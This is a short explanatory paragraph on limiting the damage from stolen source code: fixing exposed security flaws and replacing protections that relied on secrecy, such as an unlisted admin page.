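A company can still make a stolen copy of its code less useful. The most urgent task is to find and fix security flaws visible in the code before a thief exploits them. Developers should also change any protection that relied on the code being secret, such as an unlisted address that opens an administration page without a password. No technical repair can stop a competitor who has the code from learning how the product works.
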